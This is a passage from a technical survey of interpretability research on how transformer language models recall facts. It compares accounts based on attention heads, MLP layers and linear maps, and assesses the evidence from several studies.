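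Researchers often measure the difference between two logits, such as those of "Italy" and "Spain". This cancels anything that raises both equally, so researchers who rely on it will overlook most of what relation heads do. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of a 2022 study of GPT-2 by Wang and co-authors, which used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" isolates how the model chooses the right name but leaves out how it predicts that a name comes next.

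They also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits and measured how much the loss increased. They left indirect effects in place because other components partly compensate when researchers remove a whole head. The table gives the percentage increase for three of the eight relations they tested.

| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
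| is in the country of | 250 | 710 | 375 | 207 |
| plays the sport of | 17 | 254 | 346 | 483 |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191 | 11 | 69 | 189 |

For countries, the original loss of 0.51 corresponds to a probability of about 60% for the correct answer. Removing the relation heads' direct contribution lowers that to about 1.6%, and removing the subject heads' direct contribution lowers it to about 17%. The paper concludes that every group matters for every relation, which seems a little strong, since relation heads contribute little to the macronutrient prompts and subject heads contribute little to the sports prompts. Mixed heads probably supply most of the information about the athlete in the sports prompts.

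### Why a model might add up simple circuits

The researchers suggest that adding is easier to learn than selecting. To select an attribute, one head must bring the relation to the last token before another can use it in a query. When adding, a subject head and a relation head can each work without the other's output. Adding therefore needs fewer steps of composition, which matters because a model has a limited number of layers.

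Stray contributions also have little effect on the output, because the softmax exaggerates differences between logits. If the logit for "Italy" is 5 higher than the logit for "Rome", "Rome" is less than 1% as probable as "Italy", even if a subject head has raised its logit. Earlier work on small models trained for mathematical tasks found similar sums of contributions, but for language models the explanation remains speculation.

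Chughtai and colleagues also connect their findings to the reversal curse, in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" tend to fail on "B is A". Training on "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of France" could strengthen the enrichment at "Tower" and the heads that turn the resulting vector into the output "France". Recalling the fact in reverse would require enrichment at "France" and heads that write "Eiffel", and the training would strengthen neither. Many models also use separate matrices for input and output words, so "France" in a prompt and "France" as an answer have different vectors.

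The paper calls this evidence indirect and suggestive. The researchers didn't train a model on new facts and track what changed. The argument also depends only on a one-way path from subject to attribute, which selective querying also has, so even if the argument is right, it isn't evidence for one account of recall over the other.

### Information that takes a detour

Attribution by source token shows where a head reads information, which may not be where the information came from. Some of what the method credits to the token "sport" may be knowledge about Michael Jordan that had already moved there from his name.

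The researchers found a clear case in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. Its head L26H6 attends only to the relation's tokens but promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every athlete. An earlier head had apparently copied the athlete's sport to the relation's tokens.

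They ran a similar test on mixed heads in Pythia-2.8b but let the last relation token still attend to the subject. Across 18 combinations of head and prompt, the correct answer fell by an average of 167 places in the ranking of what the head wrote from the relation's tokens. Nearly all of this average comes from L26H8 and the Taj Mahal, where "India" already ranked below 22,000th and dropped another 2,860 places. The median change was only 2. Leakage can still be large for particular heads. With L21H23 and the Colosseum, "Italy" fell from first to 78th.

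The contributions to the logits still sum despite leakage, but leakage weakens the claim that they are independent and makes the split between subject and relation less certain. The researchers expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits, although they also found subject, relation and mixed heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b.

Direct logit attribution also leaves out indirect effects, so it is better at finding parallel contributions than at finding the chains of heads that selective querying requires.

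The choice of prompts probably favours the additive account as well. All ten templates name the type of answer expected, such as "country", "sport" or "university", which gives relation heads an obvious word to attend to. A prompt like "Beats Music is owned by" has no such word, and relation heads might contribute less there. In longer texts, models may also store information on intermediate tokens, which would make the division by source token harder to interpret.

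### Where the account conflicts with selective querying

According to Geva and colleagues, the relation determines which attribute attention extracts from the subject's vector. The two accounts therefore make incompatible predictions about the same head when two prompts share a subject but differ in relation. Under selective querying, the contribution from the subject's tokens should change to match the new relation. Under the additive account, it should stay roughly the same, while the contributions from the relation's tokens and the MLP layers change.

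Extraction events can't settle this, because they depend on the combined output of all the heads in a layer. Suppose the two heads in the Colosseum example are in the same layer. Together they add 4 to "Italy" and 2 to each of the other words, which counts as an extraction event. If researchers block attention to the subject, "Italy" only ties with "Spain" and "France". If they block attention to the relation, it ties with "Rome". Blocking either source can therefore remove the extraction event even though neither head queries the subject for a country.

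However, a model can't answer every factual question by adding separate contributions from the subject and the relation. Suppose Ada was born in France and lives in Italy, while Ben was born in Italy and lives in France. If each person and each relation only added a fixed amount to the difference between the two countries' logits, the model couldn't get all four answers right. The same problem arose with the first names and surnames of the four invented athletes. Some component must respond to the combination of person and relation, and either relation-dependent attention or an MLP layer could do this. The prompts in Chughtai and colleagues rarely pose this problem, because relations that share a subject usually have different types of answer, such as a landmark's city, country and continent.

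Newer models show stronger signs of relation-dependent attention. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studied facts that change over time in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For example, several clubs fit both the subject and the relation in the prompt "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and the year decides between them. Changing the relation shifted which heads attended to the last subject token much more than changing the year did.

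They then selected the 10% of heads whose attention to that token depended most on the relation, and removed what these heads carried from it to the last token. On prompts they hadn't used for the selection, this changed the model's top prediction in 52–67% of cases. Removing similarly large contributions from randomly chosen heads changed it in 8–12%.

This is far more than the handful of cases in Pythia-2.8b, but the models and prompts differ, so the reason is unclear. The experiment also removed the heads' contributions without testing what happens if only their attention shifts. It shows that these heads matter and that their attention depends on the relation, but it doesn't prove that the shift in attention selects the answer.

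The same study also found additive effects. Information about the year can reach the last token through the subject's vector or directly from the year. In three models, the gains from each route alone added up to within 5% of the gain with both available. In the fourth, the sum was 7% below the combined gain. Both routes carry the year, so they don't correspond to subject heads and relation heads, but the results show that relation-dependent attention and additive contributions can occur in the same model.

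The two accounts are compatible in that a head can use the relation to set its attention weight and then add its output to those of heads that ignore the relation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* accordingly treats additive mechanisms as a refinement of the usual account. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the lead of "France" over "Paris" comes from a change in attention to "Tower" and how much comes from components that would promote countries after any subject.

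## The view that attention passes on the subject and MLP layers supply the answer

In both accounts so far, attention brings attributes of the subject to the last token. Merullo and colleagues describe a process in which attention brings the subject itself, such as "Poland", and a later MLP layer turns it into the answer, "Warsaw". They compare this to a function, get_capital(x), that takes a country and returns its capital.

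### Stages in the last token's vector

Merullo and colleagues found this sequence by projecting the last token's vector onto the vocabulary after each layer. They gave the model one worked example, such as France and Paris, and then asked for another country's capital. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, the top word for Poland was "Poland" after layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. They call the first stage argument formation and the switch to "Warsaw" function application. In the remaining layers, which they call saturation, the top word no longer changes.

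On average, the answer also overtook the argument on two word tasks, capitalising a word and putting a verb into the past tense. Most of the models tested showed this crossover, from GPT-2 small to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Capital cities are the only facts about the world in these main experiments, and the averages include only prompts that the model answered correctly.

### Moving one vector to other countries

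A projection can't show that the MLP layer uses "Poland" to produce "Warsaw", so Merullo and colleagues also intervened on the model. They saved the MLP output from layer 19 of GPT-2 medium on a single prompt about a capital, then substituted it for the MLP outputs in roughly the last six layers on prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue this prompt with "China", and nothing in the text suggests capitals.

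The borrowed vector raised the correct capital from about 10th place to 3rd on average. The correct answer became the top word for 21.3% of countries, compared with 53.5% of words on the capitalisation task and 7.8% of verbs on the past tense task. The vector had no real effect for about 37% of countries. In GPT-J, the same method worked well for capitalisation but only weakly for the other two tasks.

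The fact that one vector works for many countries limits what that vector can contain. Leaving normalisation aside, adding a vector $o$ to the last token's vector $x$ changes the lead of "Beijing" over "Warsaw" to

$$(x + o)\cdot(u_{\text{Beijing}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}) = x\cdot(u_{\text{Beijing}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}) + o\cdot(u_{\text{Beijing}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}})$$

The last term is the same for every country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $o$ adds 6 to every capital's logit and subtracts 2 from every country's.

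| | China | Beijing | Poland | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "China" at the last token | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| After adding $o$ | 6 | 11 | 0 | 7 |
| "Poland" at the last token | 2 | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| After adding $o$ | 0 | 7 | 6 | 11 |

The right capital scores higher both times, but only because it was already 4 ahead of the other one. The vector supplies the instruction to name a capital, so the link between China and Beijing has to come from somewhere else. It could be in the vector for "China" or come from later attention layers, which the researchers left in place. The average starting rank of about 10th suggests that the vector for "China" already favours "Beijing", but this average gives high ranks the most weight, so some capitals may have started much lower.

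Merullo and colleagues attribute most of the failures to countries whose capitals the model has barely learned. Another possibility is that the model's own MLP layers normally add something specific to each country, which a vector taken from another country lacks. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests a further reason for weak results. A model's vector for "boat" encodes the word's meaning, but also facts about the word itself, such as its first letter and its rhymes. The paper argues that adding and subtracting vectors works well only in the part of the space that represents meaning.

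### Answers already in the prompt

When the prompt stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, "Warsaw" became the top word in GPT-2 medium at layer 16, and "Poland" never reached the top. Merullo and colleagues take this as evidence that the function step, which turns a country into its capital, is used when the model recalls an answer from memory, not when it copies one from the prompt.

They also removed MLP layers, starting from the top of each model. Their clearest comparison uses questions about the colours of listed objects. In one version the model had to copy a colour from the prompt, and in the other it had to capitalise the colour, answering "Brown" instead of "brown". After they removed 24 of BLOOM's MLP layers, accuracy fell by 17% on the copying version and by 73%, to 1%, on the capitalising version.

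This shows that copying depends much less on late MLP layers, but capitalising "brown" is hardly factual recall. The same contrast appeared with capital cities, though that comparison is less well controlled because the copying version states the answer, which makes the task much easier.

### Two heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) examined how a country named in the prompt gets to the last token. Their main experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They combined 15 countries with 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", to make 225 prompts without worked examples. In the projections, the country became prominent at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

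To find the heads responsible, Lv and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over all the prompts, changing only its direct path to the final vector. Two heads, L9H8 and L10H0, contributed most to the correct answer. Both attend mainly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the further their output points towards the country's own output vector (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90, respectively). Lv and colleagues conclude that these heads carry the country's name to the last token.

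The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. A head's contribution to the country's logit from the country's token is its attention weight on that token multiplied by an amount that depends on the country's vector. If that amount is positive and fairly constant, the contribution rises roughly in proportion to the attention, even when the contribution is small. A high correlation therefore supports copying but doesn't rule out the head also writing the capital.

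L9H8 seems to write both. When Lv and colleagues applied its OV circuit to the vector at the country's token, correct capitals appeared among the top five words. Some capitals appeared even when they used the country's raw embedding, which no layer had processed. They call this partial function application. L10H0 has no such mapping and is also active on other tasks, while L9H8 was inactive when they asked the model for the developers of products such as the iPhone.

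In the main templates, "capital" comes before the country, so the country's vector could already contain information about its capital. The result with raw embeddings avoids this problem because an embedding can't depend on the rest of the prompt. Lv and colleagues also tried the order "X's capital is". The same two heads remained important, but the country's probability at layer 9 fell from 50% to 5%, and the most likely word was usually "located". Adding a worked example removed this difference, so word order seems to affect the kind of continuation the model predicts more than how attention passes on the country.

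### What the MLP layers add

Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP layer's output at the last token by a sum:

$$\tilde m = b + \sum_h w_h\, a_h + w_r\, r$$

Here $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer, $r$ is the vector entering the layer, and $b$ is a fixed vector. The MLP layer amplifies a head's output if the head's weight is positive and partly cancels it if the weight is negative. The paper compares this to an activation function that lets some signals through and blocks others.

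In layer 9, head L9H8 has the highest weight, 0.08, while L9H11 has −0.64. So the MLP layer strengthens L9H8's output by only about 8% but cancels nearly two thirds of L9H11's. If this step makes the country stand out, it does so mostly by removing other information.

The switch from country to capital happens at the MLP in layer 10, although that MLP's output is almost at right angles to the output vectors of both words. To explain this, the researchers projected the MLP's fixed vector $b$ onto the plane containing those two vectors. The projection pointed almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 to $u_{\text{capital}} - u_{\text{country}}$, compared with only 0.361 for the MLP's whole output.

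Because a plane has only two dimensions, a random vector in it would score at least 0.946 about 10% of the time. Results from other models make chance a less likely explanation. The corresponding scores were 0.661 for GPT-2 medium, 0.821 for GPT-2 large, and 0.88 and 0.77 for two layers of Llama-2-7B. For products and developers in GPT-2 small, the score was 0.635.

In OPT-1.3B, by contrast, an MLP layer moved the vector for a prompt about England towards the safe continuation "not" (similarity 0.778) and hardly towards "London" (0.1). The paper says that London's probability rose as a by-product, but its table shows that it fell from 4.17% to 3.21%.

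Since $b$ is the same for every country, it can favour capitals over countries but can't favour Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. The vector that Merullo and colleagues moved between prompts has the same limitation. The other terms in the sum only rescale vectors that were already there. If the approximation is accurate, these MLP layers look up very little about individual countries at the last token, and L9H8 is a better candidate for the source of that information. The MLP layers would then do much the same as in the additive account, where they mostly boost words of the type that the relation requires.

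The approximation may be too inaccurate to rule out a real lookup. Lv and colleagues report errors of around 1%, but they divide the error in a typical entry of the output vector by the length of the whole vector. If they averaged the squared error over all 768 entries, as is usual, the error in layer 10 is about 27% of the output's length. Replacing the MLP outputs with the approximations left the capital's average logit almost unchanged (13.08 and 13.15), but this doesn't show whether the right capital kept its lead over the others.

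Lv and colleagues also correct Merullo and colleagues' description of the final stage, which relied on plots of the answer's rank. The rank stays high to the end, but in GPT-2 small the probabilities of both the country and the capital drop sharply in the last two layers. Attention heads in the last layer bring in common words such as "and", and the last MLP layer pushes the vector towards an average word. When Lv and colleagues suppressed both effects, the capital's final probability rose to about 26%. They suggest that models learn to reduce their confidence in this way because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

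### Looking up an answer or selecting it

An MLP layer can do more than add a fixed vector. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyses a theoretical model in which the MLP layer stores the facts. It receives the sum of a subject vector $s$ and a relation vector $r$, and its neurons square their inputs. For a neuron with weights $w$,

$$(w\cdot(s+r))^2 = (w\cdot s)^2 + 2\,(w\cdot s)(w\cdot r) + (w\cdot r)^2$$

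The middle term depends on the subject and relation together, as a lookup requires. The paper builds this memory into the model for its proofs, so they don't establish that training produces one.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose that the MLP layer selects the answer from attributes already stored in the subject's vector. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. They then wrote newly invented facts into the subjects' embeddings and left the MLP layer unchanged. The models answered many questions about the new facts without retraining, so the MLP layer must have learned a general way to select attributes.

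When the vectors were too small to hold all the facts, 78–84% of the model's errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation. We would expect this if the model stored the subject's attributes correctly but failed to select the right one.

These toy models show that an MLP layer can produce the answer at the last token without storing the fact. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that attention can select the answer instead, with one head per relation. In five pretrained models, they could read many attributes from the vector at the last subject token with a linear probe, but this correlational evidence doesn't identify what selects the answer.

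### Recall as a function in newer models

Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, use the same analogy but assign the parts differently. The vectors at the subject's tokens are the argument, those at the relation's tokens are the function, and the vector at the last token is the returned value. They studied Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, which each have 32 layers, and used only facts that the models recalled with both of two phrasings, as in "The capital of France is" and "Given France, its capital is".

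Like causal tracing, their method adds noise and restores one vector at a time, but it also adds noise to the relation. The subject's vectors mattered mainly in layers 0–14, the relation's in layers 0–10, and the last token's in layers 15–31. They then swapped vectors between prompts. For example, moving the vector for "France" from a prompt about its currency into one about the capital of Japan should produce "Paris".

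| What they swapped | Predictions that matched the swap |
|---|---|
| Subject | 92–97% |
| Relation | 92–95% |
| Subject and relation | 89–93% |
| Last token | 99–100% |

The ranges cover six relations and both word orders. The first two rows are the most informative because they show that the subject and relation are largely separable even after several layers. Swapping the last token's later vectors is almost certain to work, since the model computes its prediction from them.

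The results don't favour MLP layers over attention, because replacing the subject's vectors throughout the early layers is close to replacing the subject's name in the text, and every account of recall predicts that this would change the answer. Wang and Xu don't test which components combine the subject with the relation, or whether the subject's name ever appears at the last token.

### Prompts that favour this account

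The strongest evidence comes from relations in which each subject has its own answer, such as countries and capitals. Merullo and colleagues also tested three relations in which subjects can share an answer: people's nationalities, countries' languages and the kinds of animal that species belong to. In GPT-2 medium, the subject did not become prominent at the last token in any of these three relations. The model still gave the right nationality 73% of the time and the right language 71%, so it must recall many such facts either in another way or in a way that the projection does not detect.

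Even one-to-one relations don't always show the pattern. According to the paper's text, it appeared on three further tasks of this type, but according to a caption, the results for plural nouns were "mostly negative".

Vector arithmetic alone doesn't explain why the pattern disappears. "Argentina" and "Mexico" would need identical vectors if adding the same vector to each had to produce exactly "Spanish". But the model only has to rank "Spanish" first, and a fixed vector that promotes languages could achieve that for both countries if "Spanish" already scores higher than other languages for each. The restriction still matters for the Eiffel Tower example, because many landmarks are in France.

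Country names are also convenient because most are a single token. A vocabulary projection can show "Poland" as the top word but not "Eiffel Tower", which isn't in the vocabulary, so the method would miss this stage for most people and landmarks even if it occurred. With longer names, attention would also have to carry a vector that earlier layers had already enriched, because the last token rarely identifies the subject by itself.

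Merullo and colleagues speculate that both processes could exist. They suggest that when early layers can't enrich the subject, attention may copy it as it is, so later MLP layers have to produce the answer.

Geva and colleagues found that attention extracts the answer more than twice as often as MLP layers do in GPT-2 XL. This seems to count against a large role for MLP layers, but their test requires the answer to be the top word in a layer's own output. The MLP layer in layer 10 of GPT-2 small would fail this test even though the capital overtakes the country at that layer, because projecting the MLP layer's output alone gives neither word any noticeable probability.

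## What attention carries from the subject, and how the relation selects it

The three accounts disagree about what attention carries from "Tower" to the last token. It could carry attributes of the tower, such as "France", or information that identifies the landmark, which later layers then turn into an answer. The accounts also disagree about how "country of" leads to "France" rather than "Paris". The relation could change how strongly each head attends to the subject, or it could leave that attention unchanged and separately make countries more likely as answers.

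Geva et al. and Chughtai et al. expect attention to carry the subject's attributes, while Merullo et al. expect it to carry the subject itself, at least for relations such as capitals. Geva et al. also expect the relation to steer attention towards the requested attribute, but the other two accounts don't require this.

Comparing two landmarks in the same country would help to show whether an attention head passes on a landmark's identity or only its location. The head should write nearly the same vector for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre if it passes on only "in France", and different vectors if it passes on the landmark's identity.

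### A linear map from subject to attribute

If the subject's vector already contains the attribute, the rest of the model may need to do very little to get it out. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this by replacing everything between the subject's vector $s$ and the final vector at the last token with one matrix and one constant vector per relation:

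$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

They did not train $W$. They calculated it from the model's Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives how much each entry of the final vector changes when an entry of $s$ changes slightly. With $J_i$ for the Jacobian at example subject $s_i$,

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\right)$$

They used eight examples per relation, and prompted the model with each one preceded by the other seven. The number $\beta$ corrects for layer normalisation, which makes $W$ underestimate how much the output changes from one subject to another. They set it to 2.25 in GPT-J.

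The main test was whether the map's top word for a new subject matched the model's own. The researchers tried 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts. Of these relations, 26 are factual in the ordinary sense, and the others cover common sense, word forms and biases such as the assumed gender of a doctor. For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model on most subjects. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies.

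The same calculation did much worse on raw subject embeddings, which is further evidence for enrichment. Adding a constant vector to $s$ without any matrix also did much worse. This result doesn't really test the account of Merullo and colleagues, who describe a constant vector that turns countries into capitals, because they add theirs at the last token, after attention has applied its own matrices to the subject's vector.

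Hernandez and colleagues also ran the map backwards to edit the subject. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", and for Cat Stevens it gives "guitar". With $o$ and $o'$ for the final vectors in the two cases, the edit is

$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the largest components of $W$. Adding $\Delta s$ to the vector for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar". On the relations they examined layer by layer, such edits worked about as well as inserting the other subject's vector outright. For almost all relations, edits succeeded more often than the map predicted the model's answer, so a map can be good enough for steering a model without describing it very well.

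A linear map can fit $F$ well whether the subject's vector already contains the attribute ("Paris") or only the subject ("France"). $F$ includes every later attention and MLP layer, and a linear map can look up an answer as well as read one out. For example, a matrix could send the direction for France to "Paris" and the direction for Japan to "Tokyo". Its derivative is the same everywhere, so eight other countries would be enough to recover the whole matrix, including Paris and Tokyo. A good fit does rule out a strongly nonlinear lookup after the subject's vector.

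### Why some relations fit and others don't

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) examine the vector's contents more closely in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. They repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B and found a similar spread, with a match of 87.5% for countries' capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers. They then asked whether they could predict this spread without using the relation.

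An "entity lens" can help predict how well the linear map works for a relation. The lens is the average of the Jacobians for entities of one type, such as countries, in the neutral prompt "{} is known for". Applying it to a subject's vector gives a ranking of words, and the measure is how high the model's answer to the actual question ranks. Across 28 relations, the median of this measure (on a logarithmic scale) had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the linear map's success. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject was left out, and the lens also predicted success in six other models.

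They conclude that linear decodability depends mostly on what the subject's representation already contains. This supports the view that attributes are present before the model takes the relation into account. However, the lens also passes through all the later layers, so it measures what the model tends to produce about a subject, which is somewhat broader than what the vector contains at that point.

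The linear map does better than the lens predicts for the gender of names, where there are only two possible answers, and for people's universities, where the model's first token is "University" for 54 of 91 people. It does worse for fathers, mothers and CEOs, where almost every subject has a different answer. Capitals are a slightly awkward case for the explanation, because they are among the relations that the linear map fits best, yet when the model wrote freely about 24 countries, it mentioned the capital for only 29% of them.

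An attribute can also be available at the subject without reaching the output. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "England's capital is Oslo", and then asked for a third completion. GPT-J ranked the true answer first in 2% of cases. When they applied the relation's linear map to the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

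However, the attribute may not stay available in later layers. For "plays the sport of", the map worked on vectors from layers 7 to 17 of GPT-J but failed abruptly after that. When the researchers removed the relation's words, so that the sport came straight after the name, the map kept improving in later layers. They suggest that late layers replace facts about the subject with whatever helps predict the next word. If so, heads can read the sport from the athlete's name only in a limited range of layers.

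### Inputs that a head treats as the same

None of this isolates attention. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, examined the outputs of individual heads by looking for other inputs that produce nearly the same output. If a head writes the same vector for every sentence about a French landmark, then its output can't say which landmark it was. For an output $z$, they define the set

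$$B = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\}$$

where $f(x)$ is the head's output on input $x$, $D$ is a measure of distance and $\epsilon$ a threshold. There are far too many possible sentences to check, so they trained a second language model to take an output vector and generate sentences that might have caused it. They then ran each sentence through the original model to see whether it really fell within the threshold. A bad guess by the second model therefore can't enter the set, although it may miss sentences that belong there.

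They applied this to 25 heads in the upper half of GPT-2 XL on 200 factual prompts. Six of the heads almost always carried only the relation, if they carried anything, and five almost always carried something about the subject. What the other 14 carried varied between prompts.

The subject-reading heads usually carried a prominent attribute of the subject, often not the one requested. When the prompt asked who owned a product, one head wrote that the product had to do with audio. For the economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head wrote "economist" and another wrote something about the languages and nationalities around Austria. When a head did carry the requested attribute, "soccer", the closest match was a sentence about which language someone speaks, so the head could carry that attribute without a question about sport.

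Some outputs were closer to the subject's name. The head that wrote "Czech-related" for one subject wrote "Nokia" for another. The best example is York University, which is in Canada. One head's output was nearly the same for the University of York, in England, so it seems to carry the words of the name. Another head's output excluded the English university but included "U of York". GPT-2 XL associates that abbreviation with Canada, since "Toronto" and "Canada" are among its top continuations for where "U of York" is located. This second head therefore passed on the location the model associates with the name.

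This is the most direct evidence on the first disputed point, and it favours attributes, with exceptions. But the researchers used a loose threshold, a cosine distance of $\epsilon = 0.25$, because their generator found too few sentences at 0.1. Two vectors at that distance have a cosine of 0.75, so the component of one perpendicular to the other is about 66% of its length. A head could write "in France" along with a lot of information about which landmark it was, and the method might detect only "in France".

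Huang and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the relation determines which attribute a head retrieves. They say their results echo the additive account, but this evidence is weaker than it looks.

When the relation follows the subject, it can change only how strongly a head writes from the subject, and cosine distance ignores strength. Both accounts therefore predict that an individual head carries the same attribute for every relation, and any steering would show up in which heads are active.

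The choice of heads also matters. Huang and colleagues selected the heads that contributed most often across all the prompts, which favours heads that respond to any relation. A head that is active only for questions about countries would contribute to few prompts and might not be selected. They found no obvious link between the attributes that active heads carried and the ones requested, which is some evidence against steering, but they warn that relation-dependent queries remain possible.

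### How much of the relation comes through the subject

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* tests whether the relation can be identified from what attention writes just before the answer. The study used three Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each test trained a linear probe on five examples of each of five relations and then used it to classify new examples, so random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

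| What the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Output of the whole attention layer | 75–87% |
| Outputs of separate heads | 90–91% |
| Part of the separate outputs that comes from the first entity's last token | about 65% |
| The same part, summed over heads | about 60% |

The first entity is the subject in these tests, so most of what identifies the relation comes from other tokens. This is unsurprising, since those tokens express the relation. The 65% is more interesting because the probe would be expected to do no better than chance if the relation had no effect on what heads take from the subject and subjects were equally likely to occur with every relation.

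Neither condition holds. Subjects differ between relations, so a probe that detects a star can predict the relation "constellation" without any steering. The prompts also contained the whole sentence, with blanks for the two names that the model had to fill in. The model had therefore already processed the relation when it generated the subject, so the subject's vector could contain the relation. The 65% could occur with or without steering.

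The paper also splits the probe's score by source token, much as direct logit attribution splits a logit. For one sentence about a bridge over a river, "crosses" and "bridge" contributed most to the score. As the paper stresses, these attributions explain the probe's score, and the model may use quite different information to choose its answer.

### The Dallas graph and its frozen attention

Attribution graphs describe a model's path to an answer in more detail. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024). In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

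The method first builds a replacement model. It swaps the MLP neurons for 30 million learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas or capitals. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how the graph follows from this. Each active feature is a node, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

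where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its input, and the feature activates if this exceeds a threshold.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate a group of features that promotes capitals in general. Both Texas and this group then activate features that promote "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model made it output other states' capitals, while suppressing the group that promotes capitals made it output words that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland produced "Sacramento".

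This closely resembles the additive account, with one contribution from the place and one from the relation. But Chughtai and colleagues describe components that add directly to the logits, while here some of the contributions are added at the input to features with a threshold. If each source supplies 2 and the threshold is 3, the feature responds only when both are present, which separate additions to the logits can't achieve.

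The graph also couldn't have shown steering, because the replacement model freezes the attention patterns and the graph therefore leaves out why heads attended where they did. If "capital" made a head attend more to "Dallas", the edge that this head carries from the Dallas features would get stronger, but no edge would link "capital" to that change. The successful swap to Sacramento doesn't distinguish the two accounts either, because both predict it.

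The graphs also contain error nodes, which stand in for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and nobody can interpret them. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Attention scores as pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address the missing attention patterns. They write the vectors at the attending token and the source token as sums of features. With $d_m$ for the direction of feature $m$, and $a_m$ and $c_n$ for the activations at the two tokens,

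$$x_i = \sum_m a_m d_m + r_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n c_n d_n + r_j$$

The remainders $r$ contain a constant offset and whatever the features miss. Since the attention score is $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$, it becomes

$$\sum_m \sum_n a_m c_n \left(d_m^T W_{QK}\, d_n\right) + \text{terms that involve } r_i \text{ or } r_j$$

Each term pairs one feature in the query with one in the key. Suppose the feature "asks for a country" has activation 2 at "of", the feature "landmark" has activation 3 at "Tower", and the bracket equals 0.5. The pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score, which multiplies the weight on "Tower" by about 20 relative to a token whose score doesn't change.

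Steering would appear here as large terms that pair relation features with subject features. If the relation only adds its own contribution to the prediction, the attention score for "Tower" should come mostly from terms that don't involve the relation. Kamath and colleagues found such terms in a prompt about a woman called Aunt Mary Sue. The constant offset in the query interacted with general features for names, so the heads always had some tendency to attend to names.

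In their fullest example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Two sets of heads attend from the colour to "banana". The first writes features for plausible properties, and the second writes features for statements that don't fit. Pairing yellow with banana raises the first set's attention scores and lowers the second's, while pairing red with banana does the reverse. The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one stated, but they found no clear evidence of this.

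They then changed only the query side, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one. Attention moved from the first set of heads to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The invented heads A and B selected an answer in the same way, and a real model can evidently do this with a piece of knowledge about the world. However, the model here is checking a fact stated in the prompt, and supplying a fact may work differently.

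A French prompt comes closer to recall. The model completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("the opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The heads that carry information from "small" to "large" respond to features for opposites in the query and for adjectives in the key. Suppressing the "opposite" features on the query side made the model give "petit" or synonyms such as "faible". Here, "opposite" is the relation, "petit" the subject and "grand" the attribute, and the relation acts at least partly through attention.

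The method explains attention scores, not the final weights, and it can't yet automatically identify which competing tokens matter. Both examples come from one model and prompts that the researchers chose by hand, so they show that steering happens, but not how common it is in factual recall.

### Separating steering from summation

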